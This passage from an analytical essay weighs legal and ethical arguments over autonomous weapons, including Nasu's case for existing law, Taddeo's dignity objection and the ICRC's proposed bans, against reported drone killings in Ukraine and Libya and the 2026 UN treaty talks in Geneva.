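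### Nasu's case for existing law

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Nasu thought a drone might do this if its software had been trained to recognise uniforms, but that this would be harder in a civil war, where fighters often wear ordinary clothes and a farmer may carry a rifle to defend his land. His answer is to limit where the drone operates. A commander who sends it only where he expects no civilians, after taking every feasible precaution, can meet this duty before launch, without anyone having to approve each target.

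The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Nasu suggests that software could detect that a man has dropped his weapon, but probably not that he is unconscious or has internal injuries. He adds that a commander who knowingly uses a drone that can't spare such people may in effect be ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids.

This exception matters for the test near Bakhmut. The area probably contained no civilians, as Nasu's solution requires. But if the drones could not recognise a surrender, the attack may have been unlawful even if it worked perfectly and killed only Russian soldiers.

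A defender of the test could reply that an artillery shell can't accept a surrender either, yet gunners may lawfully shell a wood full of soldiers. The question is then whether a drone with a camera is more like a shell or more like an infantryman, who must hold his fire when he sees raised hands. Nasu's concern about drones that can't recognise a surrender implies that they are more like the infantryman.

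Answering his own questions also requires many of the facts he treats as a distraction. A court would ask what the pilot could see if a pilot chose the target, or what the commander knew about the software if software chose it. So legally it matters a great deal who or what chose the target and whether anyone died, but hardly at all whether such a killing had happened before.

### Dignity and responsibility

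Mariarosaria Taddeo, the Oxford professor who commented on the Ukrainian test for New Scientist, objects to the killing itself because, in her view, it takes dignity from the victim and responsibility from the attacker. Her objection would apply even if the drone killed only enemy soldiers and the attack broke no existing law.

Nasu had already answered the point about dignity in 2021. He wrote that many weapons kill without a human decision at the moment of impact, and that armies have spent centuries putting distance between attackers and their targets. He asked why a drone that picks out soldiers accurately should be less humane than long-range artillery that hits everyone in an area. The law already balances humanity against military need, and he thinks anyone who wants more has to explain what "humanity" means.

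This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to distance. It also suggests that the dignity argument condemns anti-personnel mines too. Someone who accepts that can still hold the argument, but can't claim the problem is new.

The comparison with artillery is less convincing for Ukraine, where the alternative to an autonomous drone is often a piloted one. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench at Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its crew spared him and guided him into captivity. A drone in Terminator mode might well have killed him. Nasu also assumes that the drone is accurate and can comply with the law, which is doubtful because its software has misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian.

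Nasu says commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use. That is true of the decision to launch, but there may be no one to blame for a particular death. A commander may have had good test results, and the programmer may have had no idea where the drone would fly. If the software then kills a civilian for a reason neither could have foreseen, it would be hard to convict either of a crime.

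But a human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a death either. American investigators cleared the Patriot crew that fired on the British Tornado. Taddeo's argument is stronger as a moral claim than as a prediction about who will be punished. The moral claim is that someone ought to have made the decision and be able to give reasons for it.

### The Red Cross proposal

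The ICRC shares some of Taddeo's concern and has proposed rules to address it. Its August 2021 statement, in Rešlová's collection, recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that apply force directly to people. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. States would also limit how long, how widely and where these weapons operate, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervisors who can switch them off.

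The ICRC's ethical reason for the second ban is that sensors and software would replace human decisions about life and death. It also worries about civilians and wounded soldiers, and doubts that users can follow the law if they can't predict what the weapon will do. Nasu would agree with much of that, but he would let a commander solve the problem case by case.

| Case, if proved | Existing law, by Nasu's reasoning | The ICRC's proposed rules |
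| --- | --- | --- |
| Test near Bakhmut | Doubtful if the drones could not spare soldiers who were wounded or surrendering | Banned if the target profile included people |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Doubtful for the same reason, especially as the fighters were retreating | Banned if the drones searched for people |
| Zaporizhzhia | Doubtful whoever chose the target, because civilians were nearby | Outside the ban on targeting people, but in breach of the limits on targets and places |

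The ban on targeting people would not cover the attack with the best-documented deaths, because the drone was apparently searching for propane tanks. Under a treaty containing only that ban, the attack would have been subject only to existing law, which is a good argument for including the ICRC's other limits.

Nasu doubted that any new treaty would help. He wrote that states keep to such treaties only when they share a political interest in doing so and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Anthony King, who studies war at Exeter, argues that full autonomy has been rare because human control works better militarily. If so, armies would give up little by accepting limits, which should encourage supporters of a ban.

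The Ukrainian evidence mostly supports King. AI-assisted drones missed tanks that pilots could see, and Kokhanovskyy's company never repeated its test. But Russia seems to have removed the modems from its V2Us, which suggests it sometimes prefers drones that have no link for an enemy to jam. Armies may also resist a ban because they expect the software to improve. King's point applies better to the past few years than to the next few, but it is a good reason not to treat one autonomous killing as evidence that many others followed.

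### How people have used the claims

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots quickly responded to the panel's report by stating that autonomous weapons "have been used in Libya" and that the technology "is being used without regulation". It called on states to negotiate prohibitions urgently. The response treated use as established, which went further than the evidence. Its argument depended only on the weapons being in use, and it did not claim that the drones had killed anyone or that Libya was the first case.

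The publicity did not lead to a treaty. In December 2021, about half a year later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their expert group another year, with ten days of meetings. Stop Killer Robots called the result "shockingly short" of what was needed.

For 2026, it is harder to tell which officials were reacting to which claim. On 15 June, five days after New Scientist published Kokhanovskyy's account, UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons were a reality "now upon us", according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. But his Ukrainian example was "relentless drone attacks" on civilians, most of which involve pilots.

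On 24 August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly renewed their 2023 call for states to agree specific bans and restrictions by 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," they said, as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The New York Times published its Zaporizhzhia investigation the same day, probably by coincidence, since joint appeals take time to prepare.

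The line they meant is crossed when machines target humans. "Close" implies that they did not think Libya or the test near Bakhmut had crossed it, or at least did not want to say so.

Türk was more direct two weeks later. On 7 September, AFP reported, he cited reports of fully autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine and called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026) connects his remarks to the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The press made the same connection before the November conference. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) added in its headline that no treaty covered such weapons yet. There was no specific treaty, but the general law of war already applied to the attack.

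Diplomats were more reticent at the parties' preparatory meeting in September. The automatic transcript of its first day, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, includes opening statements by China, Sri Lanka, France, Russia, the United States and New Zealand. None of the six mentioned Kokhanovskyy's test or the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. New Zealand said only that the development and use of autonomous weapons were accelerating.

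Russia had also made it awkward for campaigners to raise Zaporizhzhia. It accepted the meeting's rules of procedure on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would avoid "politicized" statements and accusations against member states, and threatened to reopen the matter if they did not. Other governments could still accuse Russia, but they needed its consent for any decision.

### Where the rules stand

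In 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it on the meeting's second day. According to the United Nations transcript, the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon for the convention's purposes, affirms that the law of war applies, and calls for human judgement and control. It also covers ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

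The November conference then had to decide what to do with this work. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama were pushing for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But all 128 parties had to agree, and Russia objected until almost five in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

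The parties agreed to work for two years to "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument, which may not be binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Headlines ranged from Bot Mutiny's "collapse" to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

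Compared with earlier decisions, the 2026 decision suggests slow progress. In December 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). The 2026 decision uses no stronger a verb than the 2021 one, but applies it to the instrument itself. Guterres and Spoljaric had wanted the rules finished by 2026. The parties have instead given themselves until 2028 to write the instrument, and any one of them can block it.

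### What proof would change

In the English transcript of the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions" on autonomous weapons. It also said such weapons could reduce harm and improve compliance with the law of war. If a killing by an autonomous weapon were well proved, the word "preventive" would be hard to defend. If that killing were the one in Zaporizhzhia, it would also count against the claim about reducing harm, though one strike can't show whether autonomous drones kill more civilians than piloted ones do.

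Proof would matter most to people who, like Guterres and Spoljaric, think in terms of a red line. Instead of warning that the world was close to crossing it, they would have to ask who had crossed it and what should follow. Only proof that a machine had targeted a human would have this effect, such as proof that Kokhanovskyy's drones had recognised and attacked soldiers. Proof that software chose a propane tank would not be enough.

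A proved case could also influence the law through other governments' reactions. Customary international law grows partly out of what states do and what they accept from one another, so if governments stayed silent after a proved autonomous killing, the next one might be easier to defend. The Geneva talks would still require consensus, however, so any government could block a treaty there.

The order of the cases has one practical use, as a retort. If Ukraine killed soldiers with autonomous drones in 2023 or 2024, Russia could answer criticism of Zaporizhzhia by saying Ukraine did it first. That might embarrass Ukraine, whose rules apparently require a human to confirm targets. But it would be a poor legal defence, because one side's use of a weapon against soldiers doesn't entitle the other to endanger civilians at a petrol station.
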